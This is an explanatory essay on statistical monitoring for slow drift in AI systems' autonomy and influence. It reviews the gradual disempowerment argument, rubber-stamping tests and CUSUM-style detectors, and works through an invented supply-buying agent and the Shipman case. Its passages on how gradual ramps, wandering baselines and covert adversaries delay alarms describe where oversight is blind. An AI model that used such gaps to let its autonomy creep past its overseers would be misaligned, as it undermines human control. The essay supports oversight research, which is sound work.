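# Detecting slow drift in AI systems' influence and autonomy

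## What slow drift is and how an alarm rule is judged

Slow drift in AI systems' influence and autonomy is a gradual, lasting change in how much those systems do on their own, what resources they control, how far they shape people's beliefs and choices, and how much people depend on them. For example, a software firm lets an AI agent correct typing errors without review, then small bugs, then whole features. A civil servant starts reading the AI's summary of a case file instead of the file, and a year later mostly signs the recommendation at the end of the summary. A sensible manager could defend each step, because it saves time and differs only slightly from last month's arrangement. Few people compare the current arrangement with the one from five years ago. By the time somebody does, the staff who could do the work unaided may have left, and going back may take more time and money than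 anyone is willing to spend.

Sequential change detection, the branch of statistics concerned with detecting changes in data as the data arrive, developed around a similar problem. A factory machine wears a little each day, and the inspector wants to detect the wear early, even though each day's output looks normal. These methods can help with AI only if some measurable quantity closely tracks the change in influence or autonomy that we are worried about, and a rule turns the measurements into an alarm early enough to be useful.

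### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named this worry and gives the fullest account of it. Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to judge, decide or steer outcomes by their own values. The paper's argument starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. For example, a government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and a general has a reason not to give an order that soldiers might refuse. Nobody designed this second kind of influence, and it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

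AI weakens people's influence over societal systems by replacing their labour and judgement. Once a system can run without people, their refusal to cooperate loses its force. Open channels of influence, such as consumer spending, weaken too, because people who earn nothing have little to spend. Kulveit and colleagues add that existing institutions already reward some outcomes that people dislike, and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

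The losses then reinforce one another. Economic power shapes laws and the stories a culture tells, and changed stories alter how people buy and vote. Ordinarily, a working part of society can correct a failing one, as when courts restrain a government or voters restrain an industry, but this remedy fails if all the parts weaken together. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humans could lose influence in a way that is irreversible in practice, which they count as an existential catastrophe. No AI system has to plot or attack for this to happen. By October 2026, the idea had reached general news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

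Feedback between domains matters for monitoring because a process that reinforces itself moves slowest at the start. The weekly changes are therefore smallest when they are easiest to reverse.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would run so smoothly. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the feedback that would slow or stop it, so society moves towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, and push back. The history of technology is full of trends that branched or reversed, and expectation alone can cause a sudden break, as when a rumour of insolvency starts a bank run. This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but a weaker reason not to watch for drift, because people don't resist a change they haven't noticed.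 The two accounts also predict different records. Kulveit and colleagues' account implies a long one-way climb, while Jedlička's implies reversals and sudden breaks. Sudden breaks are easier to detect than a long climb.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems may shrink too subtly for anyone to detect before it is gone. It suggests that once researchers have a clearer idea of what disempowerment is, they could use methods similar to time-series forecasting, or studies that follow the same subjects for years.

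### Four things that can drift

"Human influence" is too broad to measure. It is more useful to separate four narrower quantities, because each can change while the others stay the same. A chatbot with no permissions may sway millions of readers. A trading program may control large sums without changing anyone's mind, and a navigation app can leave drivers unable to find their way without it, even though it never steers the car.

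*Autonomy* is how much an AI system does without a person approving or directing each step. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) splits it into six measurable parts: the range of actions the system can take, its authority to commit its owner to something, how fast it acts, how people can override it, how much today's action constrains tomorrow's, and how tight its guardrails are. The authority to commit and the means of override together determine where the machine's decisions end and the supervisor's begin. An indicator is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly over time as evidence. One possible indicator of autonomy is the share of an agent's binding actions (orders placed, code released, payments sent) that go through without human approval.

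*Resource control* covers the money, computing power and equipment that AI systems can direct. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision, and a monthly total of this spending would be a suitable measure. Unlike most candidate measures, it has a natural unit, and accountants already keep the records needed to calculate it.

*Influence* is the effect of AI systems on what people believe and choose. The same paper suggests measuring it by the AI-made share of the content people consume. This share measures exposure, so it would rise just as fast if the content had no effect on people.

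*Dependence* is how much people or institutions would lose if someone withdrew the AI. The obvious indicator is how much worse people perform on days when the system is down than they did before they had it. These individual losses may also add up across an institution. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that people in an institution stay formally accountable for decisions they can no longer meaningfully control. It calls for indicators of how often AI shapes consequential decisions and how much influence people keep over them.

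### Adoption is not disempowerment

Most of these indicators measure how much people use AI. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects to this in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*. He points out that if everyone uses AI to write all of their code, it does not follow that they have lost power in any important sense, and many people will be glad of the help. This is a serious problem for monitoring, because unsupervised spending rises both when a firm loses control of its agents and when it sensibly automates routine purchases such as printer paper. An alarm based on that figure would go off in both cases, and within a few years people would ignore it.

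Krueger first suggests interpreting adoption figures alongside other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in the sector. Formal definitions of power might also help, but Krueger warns that someone given a remote control for the universe, without being told what the buttons do, is not much empowered. Krueger then gives three signs of real loss.

The first is *unpredictability*. People have less power over a system when they are less able to predict the aspects of its behaviour that matter to them. An artist can carry out a particular vision with a brush, but mostly picks from the results when prompting an image generator. A researcher could measure this by having users predict what their system will do and counting the correct predictions.

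*Self-report* is easier to collect because it needs only a survey, but it is also the sign that slow drift can most easily distort. People judge their own freedom against what they have recently been used to, so a person who has given up a skill over six years may still feel in charge.

The third sign is *rubber-stamping*, in which a human overseer approves whatever the AI proposes. Krueger would test for it by sending overseers examples they should flag and seeing whether they do. This looks the most useful of the three for an alarm, because the tester knows the right answers, the result is a simple rate, and the test can run every week for years. It can also reveal a loss that adoption figures miss, since an overseer who has stopped reading still signs every decision. According to a reply to the post, however, planted examples mostly cover failures the tester expects, and oversight also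 breaks down for institutional reasons, as when an overseer spots a fault but stays silent for fear of liability, or reports it and the organisation responds too late.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a more formal answer to Krueger. Its index estimates what a person, as they were before consulting an AI adviser, could have achieved alone, then subtracts what they can expect to achieve after relying on the adviser. It judges both by the person's original goals. A helpful adviser lowers the index, so heavy use does not by itself count as a loss. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of loss. A person may keep the same goals but become unable to achieve them alone, or may stay free to act while the adviser's influence changes the goals themselves. The paper models only the first kind. Nobody can observe the life a person would have led without the AI, so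 the index is clearer as a definition than as a weekly measurement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is more empirical and looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants.

People have nonetheless begun to keep watch. In the *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, another of Krueger's co-authors collects warning signs by hand, including Albania's appointment of an AI called Diella as a government minister. The Albanian government built Diella with Microsoft on top of OpenAI's models, and it had already served as a chatbot that helped citizens with online services. A ministerial title makes news, but it does not establish whether any decision passed from a person to a machine, and a list of striking events does not show how many to expect in an ordinary month. The website *Tracking AI Influence* is a dashboard meant to gather key indicators more systematically, covering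 AI's influence across economic, cultural and social systems alongside recent news. Such records have to start early, because a series that begins after a change cannot show it. However, charts alone do not provide a rule for deciding when a rise is more than chance.

### Baseline, noise and the two costs of an alarm

In Krueger's test, for example, staff at a benefits office approve decisions that an AI system drafts. Each week an auditor slips 50 faulty drafts into the pile and counts how many the staff approve. In the first year they miss about five a week. This rate is the *baseline*, the behaviour to expect if nothing of concern has changed.

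The count will vary around five from week to week. If each faulty draft has a steady one-in-ten chance of slipping past, the count will fall between two and nine in about 94 weeks out of 100. This scatter is the *noise*. Suppose the staff come to trust the system a little more, and the true average rises to six. The moment of the rise is the *change-point*, and nobody sees it. The auditor sees only the counts, and a single count is weak evidence of a change, because eight or more misses occur in about one week in eight at the old level of attention and one in four at the new one.

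The auditor therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which runs of counts set off an alarm. The rule can go wrong by sounding an alarm when nothing has changed, which is a *false alarm*, or by sounding it late. The *detection delay* is the time from the real change to the alarm. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) explains that trying to catch a change quickly makes an observer "trigger-happy", while trying too hard to avoid false alarms lengthens the delay. No rule avoids this trade-off, so a good rule is one that gives the shortest average delay among rules with equally rare false alarms.

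A claim about delay is therefore meaningless without the matching figure for false alarms. This is usually the *mean time to false alarm*, which is how long the rule runs on average before raising an alarm when nothing has changed. For most rules, false alarms arrive irregularly, so a mean of ten years still leaves roughly one chance in ten of a false alarm within the first year. An agency that watches ten indicators, each with a ten-year mean, should expect about one false alarm every year.

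*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated data to show the conflict between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. The series is pure noise until observation 500, when its average rises by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter). This shift is too small to see in a plot. The paper applies CUSUM, a test that adds up evidence of a change and sounds an alarm when the total reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 2, the alarm sounds 60 observations after the change. Lowering the threshold to 1 would make the test quicker, but it then gives a false alarm at observation 112.

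That result comes from a single lucky simulated run. By the standard approximation for this test, a threshold of 2 gives an average delay closer to 200 observations and a false alarm about once every 1,000 observations. At a threshold of 1, false alarms come about every 190 observations. How much a delay of 200 observations matters depends on how often the observations come. Xie and colleagues note that their delay of 60 observations lasts one second at sixty readings a second and two months at one reading a day. For an indicator compiled weekly, 200 observations take almost four years.

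### Why an ordinary significance test fails

The auditor could also use a significance test, a more familiar tool that measures how often chance alone would produce a departure from the baseline at least as large as the one in the data. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when this probability is below 5%. This works for a single test planned in advance, where a researcher wrongly declares a change one time in twenty if nothing has changed.

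A monitor tests repeatedly, and each test can raise a false alarm. If the auditor tests every week's fresh count at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% after ten weeks and 93% after a year. On average, the first comes after twenty weeks. If the auditor instead tests all the data gathered so far, the chance still grows, but more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how repeated tests increase the chance of a false alarm for three kinds of data, including yes-or-no outcomes like the auditor's. Klim McPherson later explained the problem in terms doctors could use. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports one of his scenarios, in which ten looks at the accumulating results of a medical trial raise the false-positive rate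 from 5% to nearly 20%.

A false alarm is certain if there is no limit on the number of looks at the data. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, warns its users that any experiment they extend for long enough will eventually reach significance, even if there is no effect. This happens because a significance threshold is a fixed multiple of the running total's usual spread, and given unlimited time, a running total of pure noise will at some point exceed any such multiple.

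Clinical trials can correct for repeated looks at the data by using a stricter threshold at each look. McPherson showed that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks brings the overall error back to 5%, provided that the researchers settle the number and timing of the looks beforehand. Monitoring of AI systems has no planned end, so the number of looks can't be settled in advance. One could make the threshold stricter every week to keep the lifetime chance of a false alarm at 5%, but the rule would then be slowest to detect a change that came late. Change detection instead accepts that a false alarm will eventually happen and lets the user choose the average time until it does.

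### From Shewhart's chart to Page's cumulative sum

The methods began in factories. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, at Bell Laboratories, devised the control chart, on which an inspector plots each new measurement between an upper and a lower limit and looks for a cause when a point falls outside. The chart is simple and remains the best rule for catching a change at the moment it happens. But it judges each point separately, so a hundred measurements that are all slightly too high raise no alarm if each lies within the limits. In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis, in which the investigator adds up the evidence after every observation and stops as soon as the total favours one hypothesis strongly enough. Wald's test assumes that whichever hypothesis is true has been true since the first observation, but a machine may run well for years before it goes wrong. In 1954 Ewan Page,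 at Cambridge, combined the two ideas in CUSUM, which adds up evidence as Wald's test does but never lets the total fall below zero, so a long spell of good behaviour cannot offset evidence of a later fault. Page arrived at the rule by intuition, and mathematicians later proved that, for a given rate of false alarms, no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay.

The proof holds for an abrupt change between two known states, with the data following one pattern before the change-point and another from then on. There is no such change-point when an office's attention slips by a fraction of a per cent each month. An early alarm would have to rely on data from the first weeks of decline, which are almost identical to the baseline. With AI, the baseline is also seldom flat, because use of these systems grows for harmless reasons. A test that treats last year's level as normal will raise an alarm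 in response to that growth.

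## One weekly indicator worked through: sudden steps, slow ramps and wandering baselines

In this invented example, the time it takes to detect a change in a weekly indicator depends on whether the change is a sudden step or a slow climb, and on whether the baseline is stable.

Suppose a firm lets an AI agent buy its supplies, and each week it counts the orders the agent places without human approval. The count normally averages 200, with a standard deviation of 20. To simplify the arithmetic, we subtract 200 from each count and divide by 20, so the baseline is 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and one unit stands for 20 orders. The calculations assume that the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from week to week. Real indicators are less regular, so the figures illustrate how the methods behave but do not predict how long a real alarm would take.

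### Building the test

The firm first chooses a change worth detecting, say a rise of one unit, from 200 orders a week to 220. Each week it calculates the probability of the latest count if the average had risen to 220, and the probability if the average were still 200. The logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second is the *log-likelihood ratio*, which measures the evidence for a change. With bell-curve noise it simplifies to x − ½, where x is the week's count in units above the baseline. A week with 220 orders adds half a point of evidence, and a week with 200 subtracts half a point. A week with 210 adds nothing, because that count is equally likely under either average. For a rise of δ units, the formula is δ(x − δ/2).

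CUSUM keeps a running total W of this evidence and resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative:

W(this week) = max(0, W(last week) + x − ½)

Suppose the order counts for six successive weeks are 190, 214, 226, 204, 230 and 238. The first count would take the total to −1, so the firm resets it to 0. The next five weeks move it to 0.2, 1.0, 0.7, 1.7 and 3.1. All six counts are less than two standard deviations above normal, so a Shewhart chart with the usual limit of three standard deviations would raise no alarm. CUSUM raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, h.

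Without the reset, the total would fall to about −50 after a hundred normal weeks. A real rise of one unit adds half a point a week on average, so the total would take another hundred weeks just to get back to zero.

### How fast the best test can be

The right threshold depends on how often the firm can tolerate a false alarm. Let γ, the mean time to false alarm, be 520 weeks, or ten years.

In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed scoring an alarm rule by its average detection delay in the worst case, considering every possible time of the change and all the data that could come before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is that the total is at zero when the change comes. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that if h is set so that CUSUM's mean time to false alarm equals γ, no rule with a mean time to false alarm of at least γ scores better.

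Lorden also showed that when false alarms are very rare, the best rule's delay is about log γ divided by D. Here log is the natural logarithm and D is the divergence, the average evidence from one observation after the change. For the firm, D is δ²/2, so a rise half as large takes four times as long to detect. The delay depends much less on γ. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 2.3/D weeks, which is under five weeks for a rise of one unit.

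With γ at 520 weeks, Lorden's law gives a delay of 12.5 weeks for a rise of one unit and 1,251 weeks for a rise of a tenth of a unit. The second figure cannot be the best possible delay, because CUSUM raises an alarm every 520 weeks on average even when nothing has changed. Lorden's law holds in the limit as γ grows while the size of the change stays fixed, and a γ of 520 weeks is far from that limit for a change this small.

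Better approximations exist for small changes:

average delay ≈ (e^−h + h − 1) / D

mean time to false alarm ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D

Strictly, the two formulas use different divergences, one measured from the new distribution to the old and the other from the old to the new. The two are nearly equal for small changes and identical for a shift in bell-curve data. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) credits the approximations to Khan, an earlier statistician, and proves that they become exact as the change shrinks towards zero. The paper studies this case because an opponent who knows γ might choose such a change.

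For a rise of one unit, D is 0.5. A mean time to false alarm of 520 weeks then requires a threshold of 5.59, and the average delay is about nine weeks. For a rise of a tenth of a unit, or two orders a week, D is 0.005. The threshold falls to 1.66, and the average delay grows to about 170 weeks. This is much shorter than 1,251 weeks, but still over three years and about a third of the mean time to false alarm.

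These figures are rough because the formulas assume the total lands exactly on the threshold. In practice it jumps once a week and usually lands somewhat above. With a threshold of 5.59, the true mean time to false alarm would be nearer 1,700 weeks, and the delay between 11 and 12 weeks. Lowering the threshold to about 4.4 brings the mean time to false alarm back to 520 weeks and the delay to about nine.

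Practitioners often skip this calculation and use standard settings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) applies CUSUM to the data that AI systems receive and gives the usual settings, which subtract half a standard deviation each time and sound the alarm when the total reaches four standard deviations. On the firm's weekly counts, these settings would produce a false alarm about every six and a half years, or about every three if the firm also ran a mirror-image total to detect falls.

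The standard settings tune the test to a rise of one standard deviation, which makes it slow to detect smaller rises. It takes about 255 weeks to detect a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation, while a test tuned to that smaller rise takes about 170 weeks at the same rate of false alarms. The test tuned to the smaller rise takes longer to detect a rise of a full standard deviation, but the difference is only about eight weeks (17 instead of nine). Anyone monitoring for slow drift should therefore tune the test to a smaller change than the textbook settings assume.

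### A ramp is easier to catch than a small step

Now suppose that the count climbs by d units every week instead of jumping to a new level and staying there. After n weeks it is dn units above the baseline, and that week adds (dn)²/2 to the evidence on average. The total over the n weeks is about d²n³/6. Because this total grows with the cube of time, it stays close to zero at first and then rises quickly.

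*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends Lorden's law to changes that keep growing. In the limit of rare false alarms, no rule can have a shorter delay than the time the accumulated divergence takes to reach log γ. For the ramp, this delay is about (6 log γ / d²)^(1/3) weeks. With a slope of 0.1, or two more orders each week, the alarm comes near week 15, when the count is 1.5 units above the baseline. With a slope of 0.01, or one more order every five weeks, it comes near week 72, when the count is only 0.7 units above the baseline.

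The slower ramp takes almost five times as long to detect, but it has risen less than half as far by then. With a fixed baseline, slow change does not escape the test, because the test has more weeks to average out the noise. The level at the alarm is about (6d log γ)^(1/3), so it falls as the slope d falls. The 72-week estimate is probably too long, for the same reason that Lorden's law overstated the delay for a small step. A rough correction shortens it to about 60 weeks, which lowers the level at the alarm further.

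If unapproved orders instead grew exponentially, by 1% a week from 200, the first few months would barely differ from a ramp of two orders a week, and the alarm would come perhaps a week sooner. Liang and colleagues show that, for exponential growth, the delay rises only with the logarithm of log γ, so making false alarms far rarer adds almost no delay. They use an epidemic as their practical example because daily infections grow roughly exponentially early in a new wave.

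The optimal test for a ramp needs more memory than ordinary CUSUM. To detect a step, the firm can discard old counts and keep only a running total, but the expected level in a ramp depends on when the climb began, and later data can change the best estimate of that start. Liang and colleagues give an example for exponential growth with readings of 1, 0 and 10. After the 0, the most likely start is the second reading, but the 10 makes the first more likely. Their practical version therefore checks every possible start within a recent window, which must be at least as long as the expected detection delay. For the slower ramp, this means keeping well over a year of weekly counts. A firm that compares only the last six months would discard much of the evidence it needs.

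The calculation also assumes that the firm knows the slope. In practice the firm would have to guess, but a bad guess does little harm here. An ordinary CUSUM tuned to a step of 0.3 units would also take about 60 weeks to detect the slower ramp, by another rough calculation.

### When the baseline wanders

All of this assumes that the baseline stays at 200. The normal count can change for reasons unrelated to control over the agent, such as when a growing firm buys more supplies or a new supplier splits one delivery into three. A simple model of such a baseline is a *random walk*, in which each week's normal level is last week's plus a random step, and nothing pulls it back towards 200.

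Suppose the random step has a standard deviation of 0.3 units, or six orders. For simplicity, this example leaves out the weekly noise around the moving level, which would only make detection slower. A high count is no longer evidence of drift by itself, because the baseline could have wandered there. The firm has to look instead at the weekly changes, which average zero if the baseline is only wandering and d if there is also a steady drift.

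This turns the drift back into a step. A drift of 0.3 units a week raises the average change by one standard deviation. Detecting that takes about nine weeks, by which time the drift has added 2.8 units. A drift of 0.03 units a week raises the average change by only a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting that takes 170 weeks, by which time the drift has added 5.1 units.

| Baseline | Drift per week | Weeks to alarm | Rise due to drift at the alarm |
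|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, noise of 1 unit | 0.1 units | 15 | 1.5 units (30 orders) |
| Fixed, noise of 1 unit | 0.01 units | 72 | 0.7 units (14 orders) |
| Random walk, weekly step of 0.3 units | 0.3 units | 9 | 2.8 units (55 orders) |
| Random walk, weekly step of 0.3 units | 0.03 units | 170 | 5.1 units (102 orders) |

When the baseline wanders, the slower drift adds nearly twice as much to the count as the faster one before the alarm, whereas it added less when the baseline was fixed. Over 170 weeks, the random walk alone would typically move the count 3.9 units up or down, so a drift that has added 5.1 units, raising weekly orders by half, is only just distinguishable from the random walk.

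With even slower drifts, the level reached by the time of the alarm would not keep rising indefinitely, because a false alarm would eventually occur anyway. At 0.003 units a week, the alarm comes after about 450 weeks on average, compared with 520 weeks when there is no drift, so an alarm is almost no evidence of drift.

Whether a firm can detect slow drift therefore depends heavily on what keeps the baseline stable. In Krueger's test, the auditor can keep the number and difficulty of the planted drafts constant from year to year, but nothing comparable stabilizes the baseline for the number of orders an agent places. A firm choosing between two similarly noisy indicators should prefer the one whose baseline can be held constant, even if it costs more to collect.

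Old records can show which model fits better. Counts a year apart differ by about as much as counts a week apart if the baseline is fixed, but by about seven times as much if it follows a random walk. The check needs several years of records from before the period in question, and few measures of AI use go back that far.

### Getting the baseline wrong, and letting it follow the data

The firm has to estimate even a fixed baseline, and modest errors can cause frequent false alarms or slow detection. Suppose the normal level is really 212 orders, but the firm has set it at 200. A CUSUM tuned to a rise of one unit now gains a tenth of a point in an ordinary week instead of losing half a point. It gives a false alarm about every 22 weeks instead of the planned one every ten years. If the true level is 188, a real rise of one unit takes about 47 weeks to detect instead of nine. *Robust Score-Based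 Quickest Change Detection* (2024) shows the same two failures in simulated data. When the running total tends to rise before any change, only a very large threshold can keep false alarms rare, and when it tends to fall after the change, the delay becomes very long.

Detecting small changes requires an especially accurate baseline. To detect a rise of a tenth of a unit, the firm subtracts an allowance of 0.05 from each count, so an error of 0.05 in the baseline is enough to cancel that allowance. Even an average over 400 weeks, or nearly eight years, has a standard error of 0.05. The firm would need undisturbed records for that whole period, all collected before the drift began.

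Updating the baseline, for example by comparing each week with the average of the previous 13, stops harmless growth from setting off alarms but also hides slow drift. Suppose the count climbs by 0.01 units a week for ten years, from 200 orders to 304. The middle of the 13-week window is seven weeks back, so on average the latest count is at most 0.07 units, or 1.4 orders, above its baseline. The score of a CUSUM tuned to a one-unit shift falls by 0.43 points in a typical week and keeps returning to zero.

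A sudden step is only a little easier to detect, because after 13 weeks the moving baseline fully reflects the new level and new counts add no further evidence of the change. Evidence also shrinks when the change itself fades. Liang and colleagues' guarantee covers a fading change only if the evidence from each new observation shrinks more slowly than 1/n, where n is the number of observations since the change.

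The drift is still visible in the firm's list of successive baselines. The firm can catch it by also monitoring that list against a fixed reference. When the firm has a good reason to move the reference, such as opening a second warehouse, it can record the reason and the size of the adjustment. After five years, somebody can add up the adjustments and judge whether the reasons account for all of them.

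### Other detectors

Many dashboards already plot a moving average, and an alarm on that line is easy to explain to a board, but the length of the window is hard to choose. A 100-week average cuts the noise to a tenth of a unit, but each new count then moves the average by only a hundredth of the count's size. An exponentially weighted moving average reduces this problem by giving each week slightly less weight than the week after it, so old data fade gradually instead of dropping out all at once. The firm still has to choose how fast the weights fall, and that choice determines which size of change the chart detects best, as the tuning of CUSUM does. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* notes that the literature recommends both this chart and CUSUM for drift, although statisticians have mostly studied sudden steps.

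With a generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test, the firm doesn't have to choose a size of change in advance. Each week it tries every possible starting date, finds the size of change that best fits the data since then, and raises an alarm if the best combination fits much better than no change. It can search for ramps as easily as steps. Researchers worry about computing time because the number of starting dates keeps growing, and they usually limit the search to a recent window. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) proposes a faster method, which estimates the size of the change from a recent window and uses that estimate in the ordinary CUSUM formula. The time saved matters for a sensor that takes thousands of readings a second, but a weekly indicator produces only 520 readings in ten years, so the firm can run the full search. It does need a higher alarm threshold,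 because a search over many shapes finds more accidental patterns in noise.

CUSUM and GLR need a model of the noise, and their false-alarm rates can be badly wrong if that model is wrong. Methods based on e-values avoid most of this problem because they assume less about the data. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) defines an e-value as a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It is like the payout from a £1 bet against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. The gambler can expect to profit only if the claim is false, so a large payout is evidence of a change.

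Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, turn this into an alarm. A new gambler arrives each week with £1 and starts betting that the change has just begun. If nothing has changed, the gamblers' combined fortune averages at most £1 for every week that has passed. The firm sounds the alarm when that fortune reaches £520, so the average wait for a false alarm must be at least 520 weeks. The weekly counts don't have to follow a bell curve, and one week's count may depend on earlier ones.

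Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They recorded the points difference in every regular-season game from 2010–11 to 2017–18 and looked for a change from an average of −1 or worse to an average above +1. The average and scatter of these scores varied from season to season, and nobody had a good model of them, so the researchers assumed only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points. They set the alarm to run for an average of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, before a false alarm. It sounded during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team in 2014.

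This guarantee can make small changes slow to detect. Shin and colleagues also offer a CUSUM-style version that follows only the richest gambler. If the firm used it with the same £520 threshold, a rise of a tenth of a unit would take about 1,050 weeks to detect, even with well-behaved bell-curve data. Adding up all the gamblers' fortunes cuts this to roughly 210 weeks, close to the 170 weeks for an ideally tuned CUSUM. E-values also don't solve the problem of a wandering baseline. The firm must still state what average counts as normal, and if that average creeps upwards for harmless reasons, the gamblers' fortunes will grow until they trigger an alarm.

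Csillag and colleagues' own method helps when good measurements are expensive. The firm might have a cheap model score every order on whether a human should have approved it, and have people check a random sample. The method uses the checked orders to correct errors in the model's scores while keeping the false-alarm guarantee. In their case studies, which include change detection, it often cut data collection costs by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

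Published comparisons between detectors warrant some caution. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Zabolotnii, 2026) withdrew results from its earlier versions because the scoring program had counted runs with no alarm as successful detections. After correction, the detection rate fell from 100% to 2% on one dataset and from 100% to zero on another. The error affected only the new method, making it look better than its rivals. Zabolotnii deserves credit for explaining the mistake in full. It is easy to make with slow drift, because a long run without an alarm can mean either that the detector will raise one late or that it isn't working.

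### Finding breaks in an old record: the Reddit study

An alarm does not show when the change began. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct a range of plausible start dates after any detector has raised an alarm. Their guarantee applies only when the alarm is genuine, and they prove that this restriction is unavoidable for a rule with a finite mean time to false alarm. Asking when a change began also suits a sudden step better than a slow ramp. Researchers who have the complete record can instead analyze it all at once with algorithms that divide a series into segments.

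In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for breaks in the discussion of AI on 26 Reddit education forums, using about 270,000 posts and comments written between November 2022 and April 2026. They sorted these into 17 themes, such as false accusations of cheating and worries about careers, and calculated each theme's share of the discussion every month. They then ran three algorithms on these shares. One, called PELT, found no break at any setting they tried. The other two, when told to find two breaks, both put them at September 2023 and July 2024.

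Yüce and colleagues conclude that the discussion changed gradually. They say PELT found nothing because there was no sudden jump, and the other algorithms marked the most prominent points in a continuous shift. Posts about enforcing rules on misconduct, for example, rose from 8.8% of the discussion before September 2023 to 12.5% in the following ten months. If the explanation is right, the study is a real example of a step-finding method missing a substantial change because the change was slow.

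PELT may have found no breaks because the penalties were too large for the scale of the data. It adds a break only if doing so improves the fit by more than a set penalty, and the penalties ran from 5 to 50. The paper describes the shares as proportions. If they entered the calculation as numbers between 0 and 1, the possible improvements were tiny. Suppose one theme's share had jumped overnight by ten percentage points, halfway through the 42 months, and stayed there. Under squared error, one of the study's two measures of fit, a break at the jump would have improved the fit by only about 0.1. PELT would have missed that jump too, so the absence of detected breaks would not show whether a change was gradual or sudden.

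The agreement between the other two algorithms is not conclusive either, because an algorithm that must return two breaks will do so even if the series is a perfectly straight ramp. Rerunning all three algorithms on the record with an artificial step added, and then with an artificial ramp, would show which kinds of change each can find.

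## A precedent from medicine: could monitoring death rates have exposed Harold Shipman?

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor, or general practitioner (GP), who murdered patients before his arrest in 1998. The Shipman Inquiry, a public inquiry, found that he had killed at least 215 people over 24 years. Most of his victims were older women, and he usually killed them by injecting diamorphine, the medical form of heroin. A GP could certify a patient's death, so Shipman wrote the official cause himself. The inquiry also found that death registration, cremation certificates and coroners' investigations had neither deterred him nor detected his crimes.

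In *Shipman's statistical legacy*, Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) describe a victim they call Laura Macey. In January 1986 she was 81 and had a bad chest, and Shipman was due to visit her at home. Her family found her dead on the sofa. An old woman's death in winter aroused no suspicion, and it was 16 years before anyone concluded that Shipman had killed her. He could falsify the cause of a death but not the number of his patients who died, so his case tests whether sequential monitoring can detect a slow harm that somebody is hiding.

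### Scoring each death

In 2001 Richard Baker, a professor who reviewed Shipman's practice for the government, counted the death certificates Shipman had signed for patients who died at home or in his surgery. He compared this count with the number expected from other local GPs' records. By 1998 Shipman had signed 224 more certificates than expected for patients aged 65 or over. This excess almost exactly matched the number of victims in that age group that the Inquiry later confirmed.

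Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, used a version of Wald's sequential test to examine when somebody could have acted, which a total calculated after the arrest does not show. *Risk adjustment* means that each doctor has a separate baseline, calculated from the kinds of patient they treat. A GP with many patients in their eighties can be expected to sign more death certificates than one with many young families. Using death rates from nearby practices also allows for a cold winter or a flu outbreak, which affects all the local doctors.

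The test compares two hypotheses: that a doctor's patients die at the expected rate, and that they die at twice that rate. Death counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that are individually unlikely but have many chances to happen. For a period with O observed deaths and E expected ones, the log-likelihood ratio is then

O × log 2 − E

Each death therefore adds 0.69 to the doctor's score, and each expected death subtracts 1. The score falls over time for a doctor with a normal death rate and rises for one whose patients die at twice the normal rate.

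The alarm threshold depends on the acceptable chance that a doctor with a normal death rate will ever cross it. The threshold is about 4.6 for a chance of one in 100 and 13.8 for one in a million. Unlike CUSUM, this test does not reset to zero, but that matters little here because Shipman was already killing when the record began in 1977.

By the end of 1979 Shipman had signed 40 death certificates for older patients, against 25.3 expected, which gave him a score of only 2.4. An ordinary significance test gives a probability of 0.004 for an excess that large. But England and Wales had at least 25,000 GPs, so about 100 innocent ones would get a result that extreme by chance.

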